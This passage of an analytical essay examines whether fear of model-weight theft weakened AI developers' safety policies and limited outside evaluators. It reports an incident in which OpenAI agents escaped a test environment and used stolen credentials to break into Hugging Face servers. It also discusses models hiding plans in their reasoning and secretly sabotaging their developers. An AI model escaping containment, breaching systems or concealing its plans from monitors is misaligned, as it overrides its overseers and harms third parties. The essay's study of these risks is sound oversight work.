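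Giving safety staff a say also does little if managers can ignore them. Wilson describes how engineers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, wrote at least six reports about corroding pipes. Managers did not follow their advice, and in 2012 a pipe failed and caused a fire. About 15,000 residents sought medical attention. That failure did not involve security, but a security manager could ignore safety staff just as easily. At Oak Ridge, Feynman got the secrecy rule relaxed because Los Alamos could refuse to take responsibility for the plant. Safety staff probably need a similar power, or at least the right to appeal to someone above the security manager.

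**An outside authority that can see both problems** can help, but it doesn't always give them the right weight. Kennedy could order coded locks over the objections of commanders who cared mainly about being able to fire. At Blue Plains, however, the EPA suggested barricades, and the utility chose the better solution without being federally required to. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was responsible for both safety and security at Erwin, yet it sealed far more documents than it needed to.

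Splitting the work between authorities also causes problems. Homeland Security handled attacks on chemical sites and the EPA handled accidents, and some members of Congress wanted to keep it that way. GAO found in 2018 that more than 200 of the chemicals Homeland Security regulated might fall outside the rules on reporting chemicals to local emergency services, so firefighters could arrive without knowing what was inside a site. After the explosion in West, Texas, the agencies began comparing their lists of sites and inspection results. This modest reform lets one agency find a dangerous site that has failed to report to another.

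## Has the risk of theft weakened AI developers' safety commitments?

An AI developer cannot remove what thieves want in the way that a sewage works can replace its chlorine with bleach, because it needs to keep its model. It can still promise to guard the model well and to stop building better ones until it can protect them. Anthropic made promises like these in 2023 and has since weakened them, over a period when the leading developers were taking foreign spies more seriously. Its published reasons mainly concern competitors and the difficulty of keeping out government hackers. They do not include a need to hurry because a thief might catch up.

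### How worried are the developers?

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that RAND had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, too low to stop a skilled government team. According to Faisal, the story relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not confirm it. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems.

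However, Anthropic had admitted much the same in its August 2026 risk report. It wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, had good enough security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or state hackers who use previously unknown software flaws.

A company's hiring and office security are better evidence that its managers fear theft than a poor rating, which shows only that they have reason to. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and tented areas. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building that houses its most advanced AI work.

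Anthropic also told investors that people using false identities had already tried to get jobs there, so that threat at least was not hypothetical.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI developers' spending on security does not match what they say about the danger. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that stronger protection could cost them a great deal.

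The International AI Safety Report 2026 found no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights as of December 2025. The accounts of the Financial Times story describe weak defences but no theft. However, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a security start-up called Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the company's internal code. Hacktron demonstrated its access by making a harmless request to change the code. Reaching internal code is not the same as copying the weights, but it is still a concern.

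Most of this evidence dates from after Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so proving what managers feared at the time requires earlier evidence. In 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members included a former deputy director of the CIA, and its policy already contained detailed rules against theft of its model weights.

### When weak security was a reason to stop

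Until 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with one standard for preventing misuse and another for preventing theft.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) based its requirements for security against theft on what a model could do. A model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon needed ASL-3 security, which was meant to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. A model that could dramatically speed up AI research needed at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop governments.

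If Anthropic could not give a model ASL-3 security or an equivalent, it would pause the training of any equally or more capable model. As a last resort, it would delete the weights it could not protect. These rules made the risk of theft a reason to stop rather than hurry.

Anthropic has changed the rules several times since:

| Version | What Anthropic changed | Its stated reason |
|---|---|---|
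| 2.0, October 2024 | Dropped protection against distillation from the ASL-2 security standard | Models at that level were not yet dangerous enough |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Few employees could steal the weights, and other routes to harm mattered more |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Turned many future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and dropped the language implying that it would pause | Competitors might not do the same, and one company can't meet some of the standards alone |
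| 3.1, April 2026 | Stated that it may still pause whenever it thinks fit | Readers had found the wording unclear |

The change of May 2025 was only a footnote, but it meant the ASL-3 standard no longer covered the people best placed to steal a model, namely employees who had access to the systems that handle the weights or could request it. The standard still covered other employees. Previously, Anthropic had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state.

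Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said people were less likely to get such a model through theft than through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's refusals. This argument about likelihood is reasonable, but an employee who stole the weights and put them online would also give many people an unguarded model.

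Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards that same month, so it may have narrowed the standard to meet it, though the timing alone can't prove this. Either way, fear of theft is a poor explanation for the change, because the narrower standard requires protection against fewer potential thieves.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

The risk of theft could have weakened the policy in two ways. Anthropic might have reasoned that it had to hurry because its models could be stolen at any time, or that it shouldn't promise to keep out the best state hackers because no company can do that alone. The texts support the second explanation.

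In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they could help anyone build a weapon.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- Anthropic might be unable to meet the strictest requirements without help. It pointed out that RAND had called SL5 "currently not possible".

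In the policy itself, Anthropic focuses mostly on competitors. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, those others would set the pace of AI development and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet.

The reference to RAND supports less than it seems to, because RAND's judgement that SL5 was out of reach doesn't show that SL4 was too, and Anthropic moved security "roughly in line with" SL4 into its recommendations. SL5 was still relevant, since Anthropic's old policy said that a model able to speed up AI research dramatically might need more than ASL-4 security.

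Anthropic's argument about competitors is stronger for theft than for many other dangers, because a thief who fails at one company can try the next. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that three companies have equally capable models and a government has a 30% chance of stealing each one. It has a 66% chance of getting at least one. That chance falls only to 51% if a single company makes its weights impossible to steal, but to zero if all three do.

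That argument fails when one company is well ahead. If Anthropic alone had a model worth stealing, perfect security at Anthropic would cut the government's chance of stealing one from 30% to zero, whatever its competitors did.

Two researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better for the company to admit its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't follow. They also accept Anthropic's argument that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

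The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, a footnote let it lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, though it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. GovAI explains that before version 3.0, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and might lower them if competitors had weak ones, whereas it now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

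Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, so the change affected its future precautions rather than its current ones. It also began publishing risk reports and a list of safety goals, and by April 2026 it had started research projects on unusually strong security. Those projects address theft directly. The risk reports don't, because telling the public that a model is poorly protected does not make it harder to steal.

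GovAI still thinks that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse. It suggests that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals. This is a good answer to the claim that a company can't promise what it can't achieve alone, because Anthropic can guarantee how many people will work on security even if it may be unable to guarantee keeping out a foreign intelligence agency. In version 2.2 it had expected ASL-3 security to occupy about 5–10% of its employees.

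### A promise that lasts as long as the lead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains some promises to delay, but they depend on what the company's competitors do. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, which in practice means models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that are dramatically speeding up AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and release until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

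Anthropic also promises that if all the competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, it will delay as long as necessary to match their precautions. If a competitor adopts one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

These terms resemble the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. Under them, theft could also release Anthropic from its promise. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead and needs six months of safety work. After two months, a foreign government copies the model and has enough computers to run it. Anthropic could conclude that its lead was gone and release the model with four months of work unfinished. The promise to match careful competitors would not prevent this, because a government that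 had just stolen a model would be unlikely to show that it had contained the risk.

It is unclear whether a thief counts, because the wording refers to competitors who "develop" such a model, and a thief hasn't developed one. Anthropic might also never find out about the theft, in which case it would go on waiting.

Fear of theft could affect the duty to delay even if no theft occurred. If managers at Anthropic thought a government would probably steal the model soon, they might say they lacked clear evidence of being alone in the lead, and the duty would then never begin. The policy would therefore allow the company to hurry because it feared theft. There is no sign that Anthropic has used the policy this way, and the company says it would strongly consider pausing even where no promise requires it.

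The policy also gives Anthropic a reason to guard its weights and describes how competitors could make that easier. SL4 is meant to defend against attackers outside any credible safety agreement, so companies or countries that had joined one would not need to protect their weights from each other.

### What other developers say about their rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

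In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society much less good if only one company adopted them. It warned that its own adoption of these safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted them too.

OpenAI's conditions, as written, are the most demanding of the three, because it promises to remain more careful than the competitor that prompted it to relax its safeguards. Anthropic commits most explicitly to waiting when it is ahead. None of the three companies names theft as grounds for relaxing its safeguards. A stolen model might meet OpenAI's condition if it became a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but the framework refers to other developers, and a government that steals a model may not be one.

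### Was theft a reason to slow down?

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies began to call publicly for slower progress. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. One of his two main reasons was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. He also blamed commercial incentives for encouraging a race to the bottom.

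Amodei did mention hostile governments when he wrote that declining to build AI might simply leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. That is an argument for continuing to build AI, but it applies equally whether those governments build their own AI or steal someone else's.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf agrees about commercial incentives but does not want Amodei to set the pace, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leading company can benefit from a slowdown that also holds back its competitors.

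Theft was a more direct concern in November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model from that month to January. The company wanted the time to better secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from making models more capable. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

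Here the risk of theft was a reason to go slower, as it had been in the old policy, because nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist yet. The evidence is fairly weak, since it is a public statement of motive. Amodei also gave alignment as a reason, and that alone might have led Anthropic to delay. But the delay is a real disadvantage for a company in a close race, even though it doesn't affect the models already on sale. If fear of theft had made Anthropic hurry, it would have started training in November.

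Harjas goes further and argues that American companies should not push the frontier at all until they can keep out state hackers. On this view, easy theft is a reason to wait rather than hurry, because faster progress gives thieves more capable models to steal.

Amodei also wants new laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles from Amodei's essay, including a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement. An American speed limit would not bind a foreign government with a stolen model, and the slower American companies go, the more that model could help the foreign government. Such a law would therefore need strong protection for the weights.

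Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal on 30 November. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This would make theft a reason to wait only if the safeguards included protection of the weights, in which case a company still at SL3 might have to stop at an early limit.

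### Did fear of theft cause the changes?

Anthropic feared theft before February 2026 and dropped specific promises that month, but it is hard to show that the fear led to the decision. If no government had been able to steal a model, Anthropic would still have faced competitors who might not pause and tests that gave unclear results, so it would probably have dropped its promise to pause anyway. It might have kept its promise of strong security, because that promise would have been easy to keep.

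The strength of state hackers therefore helps to explain why Anthropic promises less security than it once did. But this is an example of technical difficulty, not of giving up safety to prevent theft. Promising less gave Anthropic no protection from thieves, whereas the owners of the Triangle factory locked a door because they thought it would stop them.

Competition between developers explains the change better than the risk of theft does. Anthropic openly cites competition, the remaining promises depend on it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar terms. Anthropic says falling behind would be bad for the world because careful developers would lose influence. Falling behind would also hurt Anthropic's sales. Both motives would exist without any risk of theft, and the published texts can't show which mattered more to Anthropic's managers.

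The evidence therefore does not support the claim that fear of theft made Anthropic weaken its safety commitments, or the same claim about OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose terms concern what other developers do. The conclusion about Anthropic could change if, for example, an internal memo advised managers to drop the promise to pause because a foreign government was likely to steal the next model. It could also change if Anthropic later cut safety work short on the grounds that a theft had ended its lead.

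## Has fear of theft limited who can check AI models?

A developer can keep every promise in its safety framework and still deny access to people who would have noticed a fault. OpenAI and Anthropic both limit what the public can learn about their models, partly to stop competitors from copying them. But in the autumn of 2026, when both companies had good reason to fear theft, they agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

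### Staff

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security after DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, released a model that OpenAI suspected DeepSeek had built by distilling OpenAI's own models. OpenAI kept some technology on computers with no internet connection and used fingerprint scanners to control entry to some rooms. It also put staff into "tents", groups allowed to know about a particular project. While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, staff had to check that a colleague was in the tent before discussing the project in shared office space.

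The o1 tent can't have been a response to DeepSeek's model, which came out in January 2025, four months after o1. A more general fear of copying could still explain it. But there is no public evidence that the tents kept safety researchers away from a model or led OpenAI to drop a test. A safety team left outside a tent might learn about the project too late to help, but one inside could work as usual. Without knowing who was inside, we can't say that these measures reduced safety.

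In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and by early October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to an Associated Press story by Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

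Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the break-in, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable. The three researchers wrote in a public letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the allegation concerned an outside AI safety organisation.

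The dismissals may well have made OpenAI less safe. It lost three people experienced in looking for dangerous behaviour, and they fear that their former colleagues will now be less willing to raise concerns. But OpenAI has not cited fear of theft as a reason for the dismissals. It denied that they were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no details of the breach.

Rules on sensitive information also protect a company from competitors, lawsuits and bad press. A company whose agents had just broken into another firm's servers might want to control what investigators heard. Or the researchers may have broken a reasonable rule. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to their letter with an internal memo and a public statement. A memo from before the dismissals would be better evidence. Until such evidence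 becomes public, the claim that fear of theft led to the dismissals is unsupported.

Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises its own staff fairly wide access to safety information. At least 200 employees get the complete text of each risk report, and everyone with ordinary clearance gets a lightly redacted version. Those who get the complete text can object if they think the public version misleads readers.

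The same policy recommends compartmentalisation because an AI model that secretly worked against its developer would have fewer opportunities for sabotage if it could reach only part of the company's systems. Restricting access can therefore be a safety precaution even where theft is not a concern.

### Hidden reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning step by step, in a **chain of thought**, before they answer a hard question. This text is useful to safety researchers because a model that is about to cheat on a test sometimes writes down its plan. It is also useful for distillation. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, but the reasoning can run to several pages and help train another model to solve similar problems.

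When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Its stated reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the reasoning. The last is a safety argument, because if customers could read the full reasoning, OpenAI would want to train the model to keep it polite and harmless, and the model might then learn to leave out its plans.

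In May 2025, Google replaced the full reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries, and Anthropic began summarising Claude's longer reasoning. OpenAI still restricted access to its models' full reasoning in November 2026. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had to negotiate for permission to read it, according to the lab's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

The US government has become more worried about distillation. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The advisory came two years after OpenAI's original decision, so it can't explain that decision, but it gives developers another reason to keep the reasoning hidden.

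Academics without a special agreement therefore can't check whether a summary of a model's reasoning leaves out a plan to deceive the user, or compare the reasons in its answer with the steps it wrote beforehand. They can study the full reasoning of models whose weights are public, but those models may behave differently from the most capable ones.

The developers can still read the full text and have shown it to some outsiders. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided raw reasoning from their most capable internal models. METR (2026) received raw reasoning again in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

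Fear of copying plausibly reduced safety here. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding its models' reasoning, and outside researchers can't use one of the best ways to find faults in those models. But OpenAI's other reasons might have led it to hide the reasoning anyway. If hiding the reasoning keeps it candid, OpenAI may also catch problems that nobody would have seen in a cleaned-up public version.

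Developers could probably hinder distillation without hiding the text from every independent researcher. Someone copying a model usually wants as many examples as possible, while a researcher studying deception may need only a few thousand. A developer could let approved researchers read a limited number of examples, much as the EPA's reading rooms let people see the worst-case scenarios for a few chemical plants at a time. A rival might still recruit one of the researchers, so the developer would have to vet them.

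### Published reports

Anthropic's policy allows it to redact the public version of a risk report mainly to meet legal obligations or to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy. The company promises to disclose every redaction and to try to give a brief reason. Under these rules, it could withhold a description of its defences because the description might help a thief.

The rules for withholding text from outside reviewers are much stricter. Anthropic may do so only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. A footnote rules out redacting information "merely because it is sensitive or to reduce the risk of a leak", so Anthropic considered fear of a leak as a reason to withhold information from reviewers and rejected it. The policy guarantees a full outside review when a report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the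 redactions prevent readers from properly judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request an outside review of any report, though that review may be private.

METR's experience is consistent with Anthropic's promise to let reviewers see sensitive material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reports that METR saw a private version of the August 2026 risk report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and was free to publish that disagreement.

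Outside evaluators were less free to publish their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of the missing material was hard to describe without revealing it.

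These redactions hide evidence from other experts who might have helped to interpret it. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure about them.

By contrast, METR's report covering February and March found that, apart from exceptions it marked, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. The later assessment concerned ways to speed up AI research, which competitors particularly want to know about, so the difference doesn't prove that Anthropic became more secretive.

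Anthropic said it worried that competitors would learn from the published assessment. They could do that without stealing anything, so even perfect security would not remove this reason to redact. The claim that fear of theft caused the redactions is therefore unsupported, and competition explains them better.

Competition could also be a pretext for hiding bad news, much as security was for Bayer, but two facts count against this. Although Anthropic could redact unpublished information, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The published version was also unflattering. NPR reports that it raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people responded by calling for new regulation.

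### Outside evaluators

Until recently, outsiders often tested only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors the model and responds to warning signs.

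To check these things, evaluators need access to unreleased models and internal records, and spies would want much of the same material. If fear of theft led developers to keep evaluators out, we would most expect them to refuse this kind of access.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators use Anthropic's equipment and work in its offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can redact some sensitive information but can't veto the evaluators' conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

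Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive and some could help people who mean to do harm. Anthropic therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who can tell the public what they conclude. Fear of attackers is part of the company's reason for giving these evaluators access.

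A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's announcement describe two of them in detail, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms for all four:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
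|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, with access only to selected material |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error | The first phase covers only that run |
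| Transluce | The tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, and no publishing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication. A delay does little harm if OpenAI uses the time to fix a fault that affects only its own model, but it could do more harm if other companies' models had the same fault and those companies had not been warned.

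Apollo's terms let OpenAI remove the evidence behind a finding, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. These terms protect readers better than a simple veto would, because readers can at least find out that something is missing.

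Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal chat system and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations are important because employees can tell outsiders what they have missed. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

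OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to talk to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and the work they will do, but thinks OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. This is a fair assessment. The agreements are a disappointment compared with September's promise, but an improvement on the terms a few months earlier:

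| Review | What the evaluators could see | What the company could keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The finished model, a version without its usual restrictions, and raw reasoning | Anything, because OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anything, though Anthropic removed nothing |
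| METR on Anthropic, November 2026 | A private risk report and extensive other unpublished data | Unpublished information |
| Transluce on OpenAI, from December 2026 | Selected models, raw reasoning, internal tests and records | Unpublished information, and all results about internal-only models |

Jurkovic and colleagues said at the time that they expected later reviews to follow different terms, because Anthropic had engaged them before announcing the new arrangement.

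Both companies therefore widened access while their fear of theft was high, which makes it hard to argue that fear was forcing evaluators out. But they might have offered even more access if they had been less afraid. They were also under pressure to offer some, because the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the public and companies had signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent evaluators.

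RAND had reportedly given Anthropic and OpenAI similarly poor security ratings, so both had much the same reason to fear spies, but only Anthropic granted employee-like access. OpenAI may fear theft more than Anthropic does, but it may also care more about commercial secrets, legal liability or embarrassment.

Fear of theft also explains some restrictions better than others. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security problems and supplies the devices they use. Both measures could stop a spy, and neither should interfere much with the evaluation. A ban on publishing results about internal-only models stops competitors from learning what OpenAI has built and the public from hearing about faults in models that OpenAI already uses, but it doesn't stop evaluators from copying the models.

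The evidence does not support the claim that fear of theft reduced outside evaluation at either company. That fear might explain some of OpenAI's limits on evaluators, such as keeping them out of the internal chat system, where a spy could learn a great deal. But OpenAI has not published a reason that would show whether the limits came from fear of spies or from ordinary commercial caution.

### Does secure on-site access remove the conflict?

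Secure on-site access makes the tradeoff between finding faults and preventing leaks much less severe. In the earlier made-up example, each tester had a 2% chance of finding a particular fault and a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, so sixty testers would have a 70% chance of finding the fault and a 26% chance of leaking the weights.

Suppose working inside the company raises each person's chance of finding the fault to 20%. Six evaluators would then have a 74% chance of finding it between them. Even if each were as likely to leak the weights as before, the overall chance of a leak would be only 3%. Company laptops and monitored networks could reduce that chance further.

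Like the earlier example, this calculation does not account for shared blind spots, so a company would do better to admit a few people from several organisations than six from one. OpenAI's choice of four organisations helps here, but each examines a different subject, so they will not often check each other's work.

On-site access does less to protect research ideas, which evaluators can remember after they leave. OpenAI has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could discourage evaluators from taking what they know to a competitor. These rules would do little to stop a spy, so the company still has a reason to limit what evaluators learn.

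Evaluators can become targets. METR has worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so someone who broke into METR's systems might learn about several companies' unreleased models. To prevent this, METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes. METR also warns its staff not to confirm that they lack access to a model, because someone could use several such answers to work out which models the staff can access.

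These precautions make it easier for a company to trust METR, but they also keep information from some of the METR staff who are supposed to catch the company's mistakes. A researcher who would have recognised an odd pattern in a transcript may never see that transcript. The loss is probably modest, because METR shares its methods, test tasks and software more widely among its staff, who can improve them together.

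Publication is harder to reconcile with secrecy. A secure room lets an evaluator examine evidence safely, but anything the evaluator publishes will reach competitors and spies as well as the public. The Transluce agreement partly deals with this by sending the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. As with the confidential reports in Ding's model, someone with the power to act can then learn of a danger without alerting a rival. But outside scientists can't repeat the tests or challenge the interpretation, and other developers can't look for the same fault in their own models.

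On-site access therefore reduces the conflict but does not remove it. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which should make it clearer how much of the conflict remains at OpenAI. Fear of theft would be a poor excuse for withholding records that Transluce could safely have read on a company laptop, but a more convincing one if OpenAI withheld only material that an evaluator could memorise and pass on.
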